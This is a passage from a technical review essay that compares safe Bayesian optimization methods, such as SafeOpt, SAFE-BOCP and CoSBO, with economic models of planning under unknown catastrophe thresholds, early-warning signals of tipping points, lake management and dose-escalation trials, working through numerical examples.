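Tokmak and colleagues remove the complexity figure by sampling whole functions instead of errors. In one example with 1,000 possible settings, they wanted bounds that would contain the unknown function with 90% probability. The standard formula required 21,338 random functions, of which only 41 determined the bounds. A second formula uses the fact that so few functions matter, and it required only 674.

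This method assumes that the unknown function comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A user can include sudden jumps, but only by anticipating them. If every sampled function is smooth and the real one has a cliff, the bounds may miss it. Tokmak and colleagues leave open how well the method works when the distribution is wrong.

Like SafeOpt-CPC, *conformal* methods adjust a model's margins according to how often the model has been wrong. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) uses this idea in an algorithm called SAFE-BOCP, which assumes nothing about the shape of the safety function. The algorithm keeps a running score that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one, and it widens the margin as the score rises.

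Suppose the user allows 10% of 100 trials to be unsafe. With one choice of settings, the score starts at 0, rises by 0.92 after each unsafe trial and falls by 0.08 after each safe one. At a score of 0 the margin is zero, so the algorithm relies on its best guess. After one unsafe trial the score is 0.92 and the margin is about 1.75 standard deviations. If another unsafe trial follows soon, the score passes 1. The margin then becomes infinite, and the algorithm can use only the seed set until enough safe trials bring the score back down. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the share of unsafe trials within the limit.

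SAFE-BOCP still needs a safe seed set and a reading after every trial that shows whether the choice was safe. If these readings are noisy, it also needs a known limit on how often large errors occur, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. It also has to make mistakes to correct its margin, which is acceptable for film recommendations but not for a planner who cannot recover from a first mistake.

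### A wrong or uncertain prior

A planner's prior can fail in much the same way as a slope bound. In the earlier example, the marginal gain was 10, the damage was 8, and the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the planner wrongly rules out every threshold below 0.5 and spreads the probability evenly between 0.5 and 1. The hazard rate then appears to be zero up to 0.5 and 2 just beyond it. The planner goes straight to 0.5 and stops, believing that this carries no risk of catastrophe when the risk is 50%. By the earlier formula for the value of a climb, this plan loses 0.25 on average, whereas stopping at 0.2 would have gained 0.2. Half the time no catastrophe occurs, so the planner has no reason to doubt the prior.

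Lemoine and Traeger study a planner who knows that the prior may be unreliable. Climate records give a fairly good idea of how much temperatures vary from year to year, but nobody has comparable records of crossing climate thresholds. Economists call this second, deeper kind of uncertainty ambiguity. Lemoine and Traeger represent a dislike of it by changing how the planner averages over the two possible futures. Write V₀ for the value of a future in which the next step does not cross the threshold, V₁ for the value if it does, and P for the probability of crossing. Instead of the ordinary average, the planner uses

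φ⁻¹[(1 − P) · φ(V₀) + P · φ(V₁)]

where φ is a curve that flattens as values rise, such as the square root.

For example, suppose V₀ is 100, V₁ is 36 and P is 20%. The ordinary average is 87.2. Averaging the square roots and then squaring gives (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6)² = 84.64, which is what an ordinary planner would calculate if the risk were 24%.

A planner who dislikes ambiguity should be more careful than an ordinary planner at some levels of risk and less careful at others. For the ordinary planner, an extra percentage point of risk means a loss of 0.64. For the ambiguity-averse planner, the loss is about 0.74 when the risk is 20%, but only 0.54 when the risk is 80%. This planner gains less from a small reduction in risk when a crossing is already likely.

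Lemoine and Traeger identify two ways a possible threshold affects policy. Emissions raise the chance of crossing it, and they may do more or less harm after a crossing than before. Ambiguity aversion changes the weight of both effects and can raise or lower the carbon tax. In their climate simulations, it raised the tax slightly.

This approach does not correct a wrong prior. If the planner believes P is zero, the formula gives V₀ whatever curve the planner uses. The planner who ruled out thresholds below 0.5 would still go straight to 0.5.

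### Catastrophes already on their way

Even a planner with the right prior can be misled by treating survival as proof of safety. In Liski and Salanié's model, there is a random delay between the trigger and the catastrophe, and the planner never sees the trigger.

Write θ for the delay rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe already triggered will arrive. The average delay is then 1/θ years. If the stock passed a threshold s years ago, the probability that the resulting catastrophe has not yet arrived is exp(−θs). Let A be the total probability that the stock has passed the threshold and nothing has happened yet:

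A = ∫ over thresholds S below the record of exp(−θ · years since the stock passed S) · f(S) dS

The probability of getting this far without a catastrophe is p = 1 − F(record level) + A, and the legacy is A/p. This equals the formula given at the start, but writing it this way shows how the timing of past increases matters.

Suppose a planner makes one sudden step that has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, and θ is 0.1 a year. After t years without a catastrophe,

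legacy = 0.2 · exp(−0.1t) / [0.8 + 0.2 · exp(−0.1t)]

The legacy is 20% immediately after the step, about 8.4% (0.074/0.874) after ten years, and about 1.2% after thirty. With delayed catastrophes, unlike immediate ones, the planner learns something by holding the stock constant.

The legacy today would be 20% if the whole increase had happened today, about 14% if the planner had spread the same total risk evenly over the past ten years, and 8.4% if the whole increase had happened ten years ago. Two societies with the same record level can therefore have good reason to differ about how safe they are.

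The legacy falls steadily because Liski and Salanié assume, to keep the problem manageable, that a catastrophe, once triggered, is equally likely to arrive in any year. If every catastrophe took at least thirty years to appear, ten years without one would not be evidence that none had been triggered, and the legacy would still be 20%.

### When a legacy calls for going further

Without a delay, the planner stops where the marginal gain equals the hazard rate times the damage. With a delay, and a stock that rises until it stops for good, the condition becomes

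m(Q) = [θ/(θ + ρ)] · [(1 − legacy) · λ(Q)D(Q) + legacy · D′(Q)]

The fraction θ/(θ + ρ) discounts the damage for arriving later. It is about 0.77 when θ is 0.1 and the discount rate ρ is 3%. The term λ(Q)D(Q) is the familiar risk of triggering a catastrophe. It counts only if the stock has not already triggered one, so the formula multiplies it by one minus the legacy. If a catastrophe has already been triggered, raising the stock cannot trigger it again but may make it worse, and D′(Q) measures by how much.

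Liski and Salanié define two reference levels from this condition. QE is the stock at which it holds when the legacy is zero, so the only concern is triggering a catastrophe. QD is the stock at which it holds when the legacy is one, so a catastrophe is certain to come and the only concern is its severity.

Their first theorem applies when QE is lower than QD and the record starts below both. This tends to happen when lowering the stock would do little to reduce the damage. The best policy then raises the stock to a level between QE and QD and keeps it there, without ever lowering it. The higher the legacy at the stopping point, the higher that level is. If a catastrophe is probably coming anyway and the planner can do little to reduce the damage, it makes sense to enjoy the benefits until it arrives.

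One example is a pandemic, where the stock is the number of people infected. Social distancing reduces both infections and economic output, and too many infections may eventually cause the health system to collapse. In one simulation, where the planner gives a high priority to the economy, QE is 50 and QD is 110 in the model's units. A planner who starts with a higher legacy allows more infections in the end. The legacy also grows during the simulation because infections rise quickly.

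In the example with a gain of 10 and a damage of 8, the damage is the same at every stock, so D′(Q) is zero and the planner gains nothing by retreating. Without a delay, the planner stops at 0.2. With the delay and discount rates above, a planner with no legacy would stop at about 0.38, only because the damage comes later. A planner whose legacy was 20% on reaching the stopping point would go to about 0.51.

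If this planner could raise the stock all at once, going all the way to 1 would be better than stopping anywhere before it, even though it makes a catastrophe certain. After a sudden jump from 0 to Q, the legacy is Q. The factor 1 − Q then cancels the denominator of the hazard rate, 1/(1 − Q), so the expected cost of each further unit stays at about 6.2, which is always less than the gain of 10. Liski and Salanié find something similar in their model of a carbon budget. When the gain from emissions is large enough compared with the extra damage they would cause, there is a critical legacy above which the best policy is never to stop emitting.

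### When a legacy calls for retreat

The second theorem applies when QD is lower than QE, which tends to happen when the damage depends strongly on the stock at the time of the catastrophe. A high legacy is then a reason to lower the stock. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks and the planner can raise the stock again.

Suppose that lowering the stock by one unit means giving up a benefit of 10, which the planner can recover later by raising the stock again. At a discount rate of 3%, delaying the benefit by a year loses the planner about 0.3. Suppose also that each extra unit of stock adds 100 to the damage if the catastrophe arrives. Just after the step in the earlier example, the legacy is 20%, and the chance that the catastrophe arrives within a year is about 1.9%. If it does, the lower stock avoids 100 of damage, but the planner can no longer recover the 10. The expected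 gain from lowering the stock for a year is therefore 1.9% of 90, or about 1.7. This is well above the 0.3 lost through delay, so lowering the stock is clearly worthwhile. After thirty years without a catastrophe, the legacy is 1.2% and the expected gain is only about 0.1 a year, so it is better to raise the stock again.

The theorem also gives the final level of the stock, for paths that settle below QN and below the highest possible threshold. If the record starts below QE, the stock ends at QE. It may fall first, in which case the planner stops experimenting and starts again when the stock later rises past the old record. If the record is already above QE, the stock returns to the record and stays there, which is safe in the sense that returning cannot trigger anything new. In either case, the legacy affects how far and how long the planner retreats, but not where the stock ends up.

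In the pandemic model, a planner who prioritizes saving lives and starts with 230 infections immediately imposes a complete lockdown. A higher legacy means a longer lockdown and a slower recovery, but infections always return to 230 if the health system survives.

Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden adopted lenient policies during Covid-19 while Finland and Norway were strict. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain, and they interpret this as belief in a high legacy. But their theorems support only part of this explanation. Under the first, a low legacy lowers the ceiling on infections but does not cause an early cut. Under the second, it makes the lockdown milder. Neither theorem shows that a low legacy alone would lead to a strict lockdown, so the countries' priorities or circumstances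 may also have differed.

### A crossing that raises the risk

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) presents a separately developed model in which crossing the threshold raises the yearly rate of catastrophe from zero to a fixed number, θ. The planner does not see the crossing. The probability of surviving to any date follows the same formula as in the model of a delayed catastrophe. If a sudden step has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold and θ is 0.1 a year, the planner's belief that the crossing has happened falls from 20% to 8.4% after ten years without a catastrophe, as it does in the delayed model.

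In Guillouet and Martimort's model, the stock can only grow, it affects the planner only through the risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe ends all further benefits. The planner cannot limit the damage by lowering the stock, so there is no equivalent of the retreat in Liski and Salanié's second theorem. If there is an upper limit to where the threshold might be, the best policy always reaches it eventually, and the planner can choose only how fast to get there.

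Guillouet and Martimort describe three influences on this speed. The planner has a reason to go slowly as long as the threshold may lie ahead, because crossing it is irreversible. Survival strengthens this reason by making it more likely that the threshold lies ahead. Close to the upper limit, the planner becomes nearly certain that the stock has already crossed the threshold. This reduces the value of caution and pushes the speed up.

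In one example, there is a 90% chance that the stock has crossed the threshold before the planner begins. Otherwise the threshold lies at a stock of 10. Crossing raises the catastrophe rate from 0 to 1. A planner who ignored the future would raise the stock at a rate of 2, and one who knew that the threshold was at 10 would begin at about 0.59. The uncertain planner begins at about 1.85, because there is probably nothing left to protect. After five units of time without a catastrophe, the probability that the stock has already crossed the threshold falls to about 6%. By then the uncertain planner is raising the stock more slowly than the informed one would at the same date. It stays slower, and keeps slowing down, until the stock reaches 10. At that point the stock has certainly crossed the threshold, and the planner switches to a rate of 2.

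### Where SafeOpt's guarantee fails

SafeOpt's safety proof must show that the confidence intervals contain the true values before it can use the Lipschitz test. It cannot show this if harm takes time to appear.

The proof assumes that each reading equals the true safety value plus random noise that averages zero. Suppose a clinician records a patient's comfort a few minutes after stimulation, but some injuries appear only a week later. Each reading is then

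reading = true safety value + harm not yet visible + noise

The invisible harm makes every affected reading too high, so repeating the measurement only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The Lipschitz test is still logically valid, but the lower bounds it uses are wrong. LoSBO has the same weakness, because y − E is a lower bound on the true value only if E is large enough to cover the invisible harm.

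In the example with g(x) = 0.6 − x, suppose that only half of the effect of x shows up in time for the reading, so the learner sees 0.6 − x/2. The slope bound of 2 is valid for both functions, and the readings have no noise. From the reading of 0.6 at 0, the learner certifies choices up to 0.3, as before. At 0.3 it reads 0.45 instead of 0.3, which raises the limit to 0.525. At 0.525 it reads about 0.34, which raises the limit to about 0.69, beyond the true boundary at 0.6. The learner's next trial may therefore be unsafe, even though it has taken only small steps, with a valid slope bound and noise-free readings.

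If a choice is certified as safe before its harm appears, later evidence may not correct the mistake. SafeOpt and LoSBO never remove a choice from the safe set once they have certified it. If the harm appears while the learner is trying another setting, the model attributes it to that setting. SAFE-BOCP has a similar problem because it relies on feedback after each trial about whether the choice was safe. If the harm has not appeared yet, the algorithm counts the trial as safe and lowers its running score, which can narrow the safety margin for the next trial.

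## What could each field take from the other?

The planner is at a disadvantage mainly because there is nothing to measure before the catastrophe. But some ecologists and climate scientists think many systems change measurably as they approach a threshold. If so, a planner could use those changes much as SafeOpt uses its readings.

### Warning signs before a threshold

Weather and other disturbances constantly push a lake or an ocean current away from its usual state, and it then drifts back. Near some kinds of threshold the forces that pull it back weaken, so it recovers more slowly. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, describe the usual model. If y is the distance from the usual state, then

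dy = −αy dt + σ dW

where α is the recovery rate and σ dW stands for random shocks. If someone takes readings at intervals of Δ, the correlation between one reading and the next is exp(−αΔ), and the variance settles at σ²/(2α). As α falls towards zero, successive readings become more alike and the swings get larger. If α drops from 1 to 0.2 a year, for instance, the correlation between yearly readings rises from 0.37 to 0.82 and the variance grows fivefold. These two statistics are the classic early-warning signals.

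Even an unreliable signal could be worth having. The planner in the earlier example has stopped at 0.2, with a gain of 10 and a damage of 8, and there is a 12.5% chance that the threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose a test raises an alarm 80% of the time when the threshold is that close and 20% of the time when it isn't. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to 3.4%, and it becomes worthwhile to go on to 0.3. The test is worth about 0.51 to this planner, more than twice as much as moving from 0 to 0.2. A worse test, with rates of 60% and 40%, is still worth 0.15, but the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only to 8.7%, so a planner who accepts at most a 5% risk on the step couldn't use it.

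These calculations require known error rates, and the evidence on those is discouraging. One experiment gave an encouraging result. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, monitored an adjacent lake for comparison, and found warning signals of the shift. This shows that the signals can appear in a whole ecosystem, but two lakes are too few to estimate how often an alarm would be false.

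*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the signals on ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded each hive's temperature every 20 minutes. The researchers scored each signal by how well it separated the two groups, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for doing no better than guessing.

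| Signal | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and correlation often rose in the collapsing colonies, as the theory predicts, but they rose in healthy ones too. The scores are rough because there were so few hives. In simulations of a colony, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, far longer than a beekeeper can wait.

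Results for the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, come from climate models. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) analyses 50,000 simulated collapses and finds that the standard signals had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) reports another simulation in which both variance and correlation fell before the collapse. Herrera-Marín's indicator gave a warning 77 years before that collapse, but the same timing rule failed a blind test on the recovery phase. In further simulations, the indicator gave warning of all four transitions caused by outside forcing and none of the three caused by random fluctuations.

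A system can also slow down when no threshold is near, or be near one without slowing down. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that other processes can produce the same signals. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) uses three simple models to show that, in systems with several interacting variables, the signals may emerge only very close to the threshold.

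Warnings can also come too late if the planner moves quickly. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulated a system under a fast-changing driver and found that the variance rose sharply only long after the driver had passed the point of no return. An alarm at that stage is evidence about the legacy, the chance that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe. It could still be useful, because reversing the driver quickly enough sometimes restores the system.

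The transfer works only if the planner has a signal with error rates measured on comparable systems, and if the signal arrives while stopping still helps. A beekeeper with hundreds of hives could eventually measure those error rates, but nobody can do so for the climate because there are no earlier collapses under similar conditions to test against. Choosing the signal that best fits the distant past doesn't solve this. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that a signal tuned to past events may give false alarms or fail to warn of future events.

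### Could anyone justify a slope bound?

An alarm, or the lack of one, only changes the odds that a step will cross the threshold. To certify that the step is safe, as SafeOpt does, the planner would also need a limit on how fast the recovery rate can fall.

For the best-studied kind of threshold, a fold, the mathematics offers some hope. At a fold, a stable state merges with an unstable one and both disappear. Near it the recovery rate follows

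α ≈ 2√(k · d)

where d is the distance left to the threshold and k is a constant. This curve becomes infinitely steep as d reaches zero, so no Lipschitz constant is large enough for α. But α² ≈ 4kd is a straight line. A planner who knew k could use α² as the safety measure and 4k as the slope bound.

α² follows a straight line only close to the fold. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) discusses a standard example, dx/dt = x − x³ + μ, in which extending the line always predicts the threshold too early. At μ = 0, α² is 4 and falls by 12 per unit decrease in μ, so the line reaches zero at μ = −0.333. The real threshold is at μ = −0.385. The error is on the safe side in this example because α² falls more slowly as μ approaches the threshold.

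In other systems, α² can start falling more steeply without warning. Suppose a system has two ways of recovering, and the slower one determines what an observer measures. If x is the driver, α² is 1 − 0.2x for the first and 4 − 8x for the second. The first is slower until x reaches about 0.38, so extrapolating from measurements up to that point puts the threshold at x = 5. Beyond that point the second is slower, and the system tips at x = 0.5. Du Plessis and colleagues list this kind of switch among the reasons extrapolation fails, along with a driver that changes speed and a smaller tipping event before the main one.

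A slope bound would therefore need a model of the mechanism good enough to rule out such hidden changes. That may be possible for a small, well-studied system, but it seems infeasible for the climate, where even the number of possible end states is uncertain. Lohmann cites simulations in which the Greenland ice sheet has four alternative stable states, including some where only the northern or southern part has collapsed.

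### Learning from other lakes

A planner with several similar systems could experiment on one to protect the rest. *Can We Predict Thresholds Without Crossing Them?*, a chapter by the ecologist Stephen Carpenter, first examines what a manager can learn from a single lake. Farms around the lake release phosphorus, some of which settles in the sediment. If the water holds too much phosphorus, the sediment starts releasing phosphorus back into it and the lake turns from clear to murky. In Carpenter's simulation, the manager measures the phosphorus every year, re-estimates the threshold and sets a target for next year's inflow.

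| Strategy | Target for the inflow | Chance that the lake turns murky |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 10% higher if the water is clear enough, otherwise 10% lower | 69% |
| Fixed | The same every year | 23% |
| Fixed with precaution | The same, but cut to a quarter after a warning | 5% |
| Experimental | Random, from ten levels | 70% |
| Experimental with precaution | Random, but cut to a quarter after a warning | 56% |

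The manager knew the right equations and had graded readings, but learned little about the threshold unless the lake crossed it. At phosphorus level P, the sediment releases a share P⁸/(m⁸ + P⁸) of its maximum, where m is the level at which release is half the maximum. At half of m the share is only 0.4%, so the manager could learn almost nothing about m from readings there. The warnings still helped the manager avoid the shift, but they came only a year or two ahead, and the manager had to be able to cut the inflow by three quarters at once.

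The calculation changes when there are many lakes. Suppose, in the planner's example, that two lakes have the same threshold. If both managers stop at 0.2, they gain a total of 0.4 on average. If one manager instead continues until the lake crosses the threshold, that manager gains 5 on average but loses 8, a net loss of 3. The other manager can then stop just below the threshold and gain 5 on average, which makes the total gain 2. If the two thresholds can differ by up to 0.1, the second manager has to stop 0.1 below the first lake's threshold, and the total falls to about 1. If the thresholds are unrelated, the second manager learns nothing from the experiment, and the first still has a net loss of 3.

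Carpenter states the same condition in his *Outline of Excellence in Ecology volume* (2003), that experiments pay off if managers are willing to assume that information is exchangeable across similar lakes. The damage also has to stay in the experimental lake. Someone has to agree to host the experiment, since in the example the experimental lake loses 3 while its neighbour gains 5. The neighbour could pay compensation, but only if the two sides agree on it before anyone knows where the threshold is.

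Deliberate experiments may be less valuable when a manager would learn quickly anyway. Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, study one lake whose phosphorus threshold is either 0.2 or 0.7. Above the threshold, the sediment adds 0.2 to the phosphorus each year, but the lake can recover if the manager cuts the inflow. A passive manager updates the odds of the two thresholds each year but plans as if they will never change again. An active manager also considers how today's decision affects what the next reading will reveal, so any difference between their decisions is an experiment.

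Experiments are worthwhile only when the manager gives the lower threshold a probability of more than about 40%. When both thresholds seem equally likely, the active manager experiments by allowing more phosphorus than the passive one if the lake is between the two possible thresholds, and less if it is very clean or very polluted. The expected benefit is small. Over simulated centuries, the active manager did better in 89% of runs when the threshold was 0.7 but in only 45% when it was 0.2, and the average difference was not statistically significant in either case. In one pair of simulations, random variation alone brought the passive manager close to the truth within a few decades. The benefit would be larger if the result applied to a hundred lakes, while the cost of the experiment would stay the same.

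### Choosing the failure allowance

Users of SafeOpt usually set the failure allowance δ by convention, at 5% or 1%. An economist would weigh what users give up by choosing a smaller δ against the damage it prevents.

Under the StageOpt formula given earlier, with the same figures, the margin is about 2.53 standard deviations when δ, the permitted chance of a breach, is 5%, and 2.60 when it is 0.1%. The number of trials grows with the square of the margin, so the lower limit requires about 6% more trials. A run of 100 trials would need about six more to reduce the permitted chance of a breach by 4.9 percentage points. This is worthwhile if avoiding a breach is worth running about 115 more trials. That is clearly the case when a patient or an expensive machine is at risk, so 5% looks too lax in those cases.

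The comparison works only if δ is close to the real chance of failure, and Fiedler and colleagues' tests showed that the two can be far apart. If there is a 2% chance that the assumptions are false, cutting δ from 0.1% to 0.01% hardly changes the overall risk. Checking the assumptions would be a better use of the money.

### Deciding when to stop expanding

GoOSE and M-SafeOpt already save trials by expanding the safe set only where doing so could help. An economic rule would go further and skip regions that probably contain nothing worth the search.

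Suppose that enlarging the safe set would take 20 trials, each costing 1, and that there is a 30% chance of finding a setting that is better by 0.5 each time someone uses it. The search is worthwhile if

0.3 × 0.5 × number of later uses > 20

or after about 133 uses. An antenna that will use the setting every day for a year passes this test, but a patient who needs two months of daily treatment does not. The difficulty is the 30%. Far from its data, a Gaussian process falls back on its prior, so the answer depends largely on what the user assumed at the start.

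People seem to stop expanding very early. Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016) asked in *Better safe than sorry* whether people explore risky functions as SafeOpt does. In their first experiment, 61 participants tried to earn points by choosing among 21 positions on a line, each with an unknown payoff. Each round allowed ten choices but ended at once if a payoff fell below a red line. On average, half of the positions were unsafe. Participants began each round knowing one safe position.

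The researchers then worked out which positions SafeOpt would have labeled as safe, as possible maximizers and as possible expanders, and estimated how each label affected the odds that a participant chose a position. Being safe multiplied the odds by about 4.8, and being a possible maximizer multiplied them by 5.6. Being a possible expander multiplied them by only 1.1, an effect that was not statistically significant.

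In the second experiment, 62 participants chose from a grid of 441 points, and half of the rounds had a safety limit. In those rounds, being safe multiplied the odds that participants chose a point by about 8, being a possible maximizer by 1.3, and being a possible expander by almost exactly 1. Participants stayed close to the starting point but did not survive longer than they would have by choosing at random. Even without the limit, they preferred points above the cut-off from the other rounds, perhaps out of habit.

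Schulz and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt describes people's behaviour well, but these figures fit Safe-UCB better, since Safe-UCB never tries an option just to enlarge the safe set. The figures are also not proof that people are too cautious. Participants earned points on every choice and had at most ten choices, so they had little time to benefit from a larger safe set. An experiment that varied the number of rounds in which people could use what they had found would distinguish fear from a correct judgment that exploring further wasn't worthwhile.

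### Keeping track of hidden harm

SafeOpt has no equivalent of the planner's legacy, although a clinician may need one. Suppose each new stimulation pattern has a 2% chance of causing a hidden injury that becomes visible at a constant daily rate, after seven days on average. If the clinician tries ten new patterns on ten consecutive days and sees no injury, there is about an 11% chance that at least one hidden injury has already occurred. If the clinician tries one pattern a week instead, the chance after the tenth is about 3%. A learner that tracked this probability could pause whenever it exceeded a limit.

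Calculating it requires knowing roughly how long injuries take to appear and how likely each trial is to cause one. The delay may be known from earlier patients, but the risk of each trial is harder to determine because δ does not give it. SafeOpt would also need to be able to remove choices from the safe set and to consider earlier trials when an injury appears.

The learner shouldn't always respond to a legacy as the planner does. A high legacy sometimes gives the planner a reason to go further, but a clinician can usually still limit the harm by stopping.

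### Borrowing a neighbour's readings

Machine-learning researchers have their own version of learning from other lakes. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, consider a phone company that has to set the tilt of a new antenna without leaving too many users with a weak signal. Testing one setting can take a day. Their algorithm, CoSBO, starts with data from another antenna:

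1. It compares how the antennas respond to changes in a different setting, the width of the beam, and picks the neighbour with the highest correlation.
2. It copies ten of that neighbour's data points for tilt, including the safety readings, into the new antenna's model.
3. It gives the copied points less weight than the antenna's own readings, depending on the correlation.
4. It then runs the version of SafeOpt with separate safety measures.

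Castell Blasco and Bouton tested CoSBO on 15 simulated networks, with ten starting points in each. With good neighbours, it found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt, which could save a week. When they used the least similar neighbours, with an average correlation of 0.15 for tilt, it did about as well as SafeOpt alone. In one run, data from the neighbours let CoSBO identify three separate safe regions, which SafeOpt could not have done from a single starting point.

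Borrowed safety readings are riskier than borrowed performance readings, and correlation is a poor test of whether to trust them. Suppose the neighbour's safety value is 0.6 − x and the new antenna's is 0.3 − x. Their correlation is exactly 1, so CoSBO would treat the neighbour's readings as if they came from the new antenna. But at x = 0.5 the neighbour's value is 0.1, which is safe, while the new antenna's is −0.2, which is unsafe. In the simulations, the researchers reduced such differences by rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1, using true minimum and maximum values that a real operator would not know. For the safety guarantee to carry over, someone would have to state a limit on how far two antennas' safety values can differ at the same setting. Roderick and colleagues' analogy-based method requires this kind of bound.

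### Dose-finding trials

Cancer researchers already combine several of these ideas when they look for the maximum tolerated dose of a new drug. They assume that risk rises with the dose, which plays the part of a slope bound in linking one dose to another. They also observe each patient's reactions, and they set an explicit limit on the chance of an overdose. Escalation with overdose control, the rule in Lee's simulated trials, works as follows:

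1. The doctors state how likely they think each possible maximum tolerated dose is, and choose a limit α.
2. They give the next group of patients the highest dose that has a probability of at most α of being too high.
3. They record the reactions and update the probabilities.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the trial ends.

Suppose the maximum tolerated dose is equally likely to be 100, 200, 300 or 400 mg. At that dose one patient in three has a severe reaction, and the risk is proportional to the dose. With α at 0.25, the first three patients get 200 mg, because the chance of the dose being too high is 25% at 200 mg and 50% at 300 mg. If none of them has a severe reaction, the probability that 300 mg is too high falls to 24%, and the next group gets 300 mg. If one does, that probability falls only to 47%, and the dose stays at 200 mg. If two do, the probability that 200 mg is too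 high rises to 52%, and the dose drops to 100 mg.

A looser limit makes the trial faster and more dangerous:

| | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First dose | 200 mg | 300 mg |
| Chance that the first dose is too high | 25% | 50% |
| Expected severe reactions among the first three patients | 1.04 | 1.56 |
| Patients treated before anyone gets 400 mg, if nobody has a severe reaction | 12 | 3 |

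Graded readings can remove much of this conflict. Suppose the doctors record a toxicity score that is proportional to the dose and averages 1 at the maximum tolerated dose, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between patients. If the drug's true limit is 400 mg and each group's average score matches its expected value, the stricter rule reaches 400 mg after six patients instead of twelve. The score helps because it rises steadily with the dose. If it stayed near zero until just below the limit, a low score at 200 mg would fit a limit of 300 mg as well as one of 400 mg, and the doctors would be almost as badly informed as the planner.
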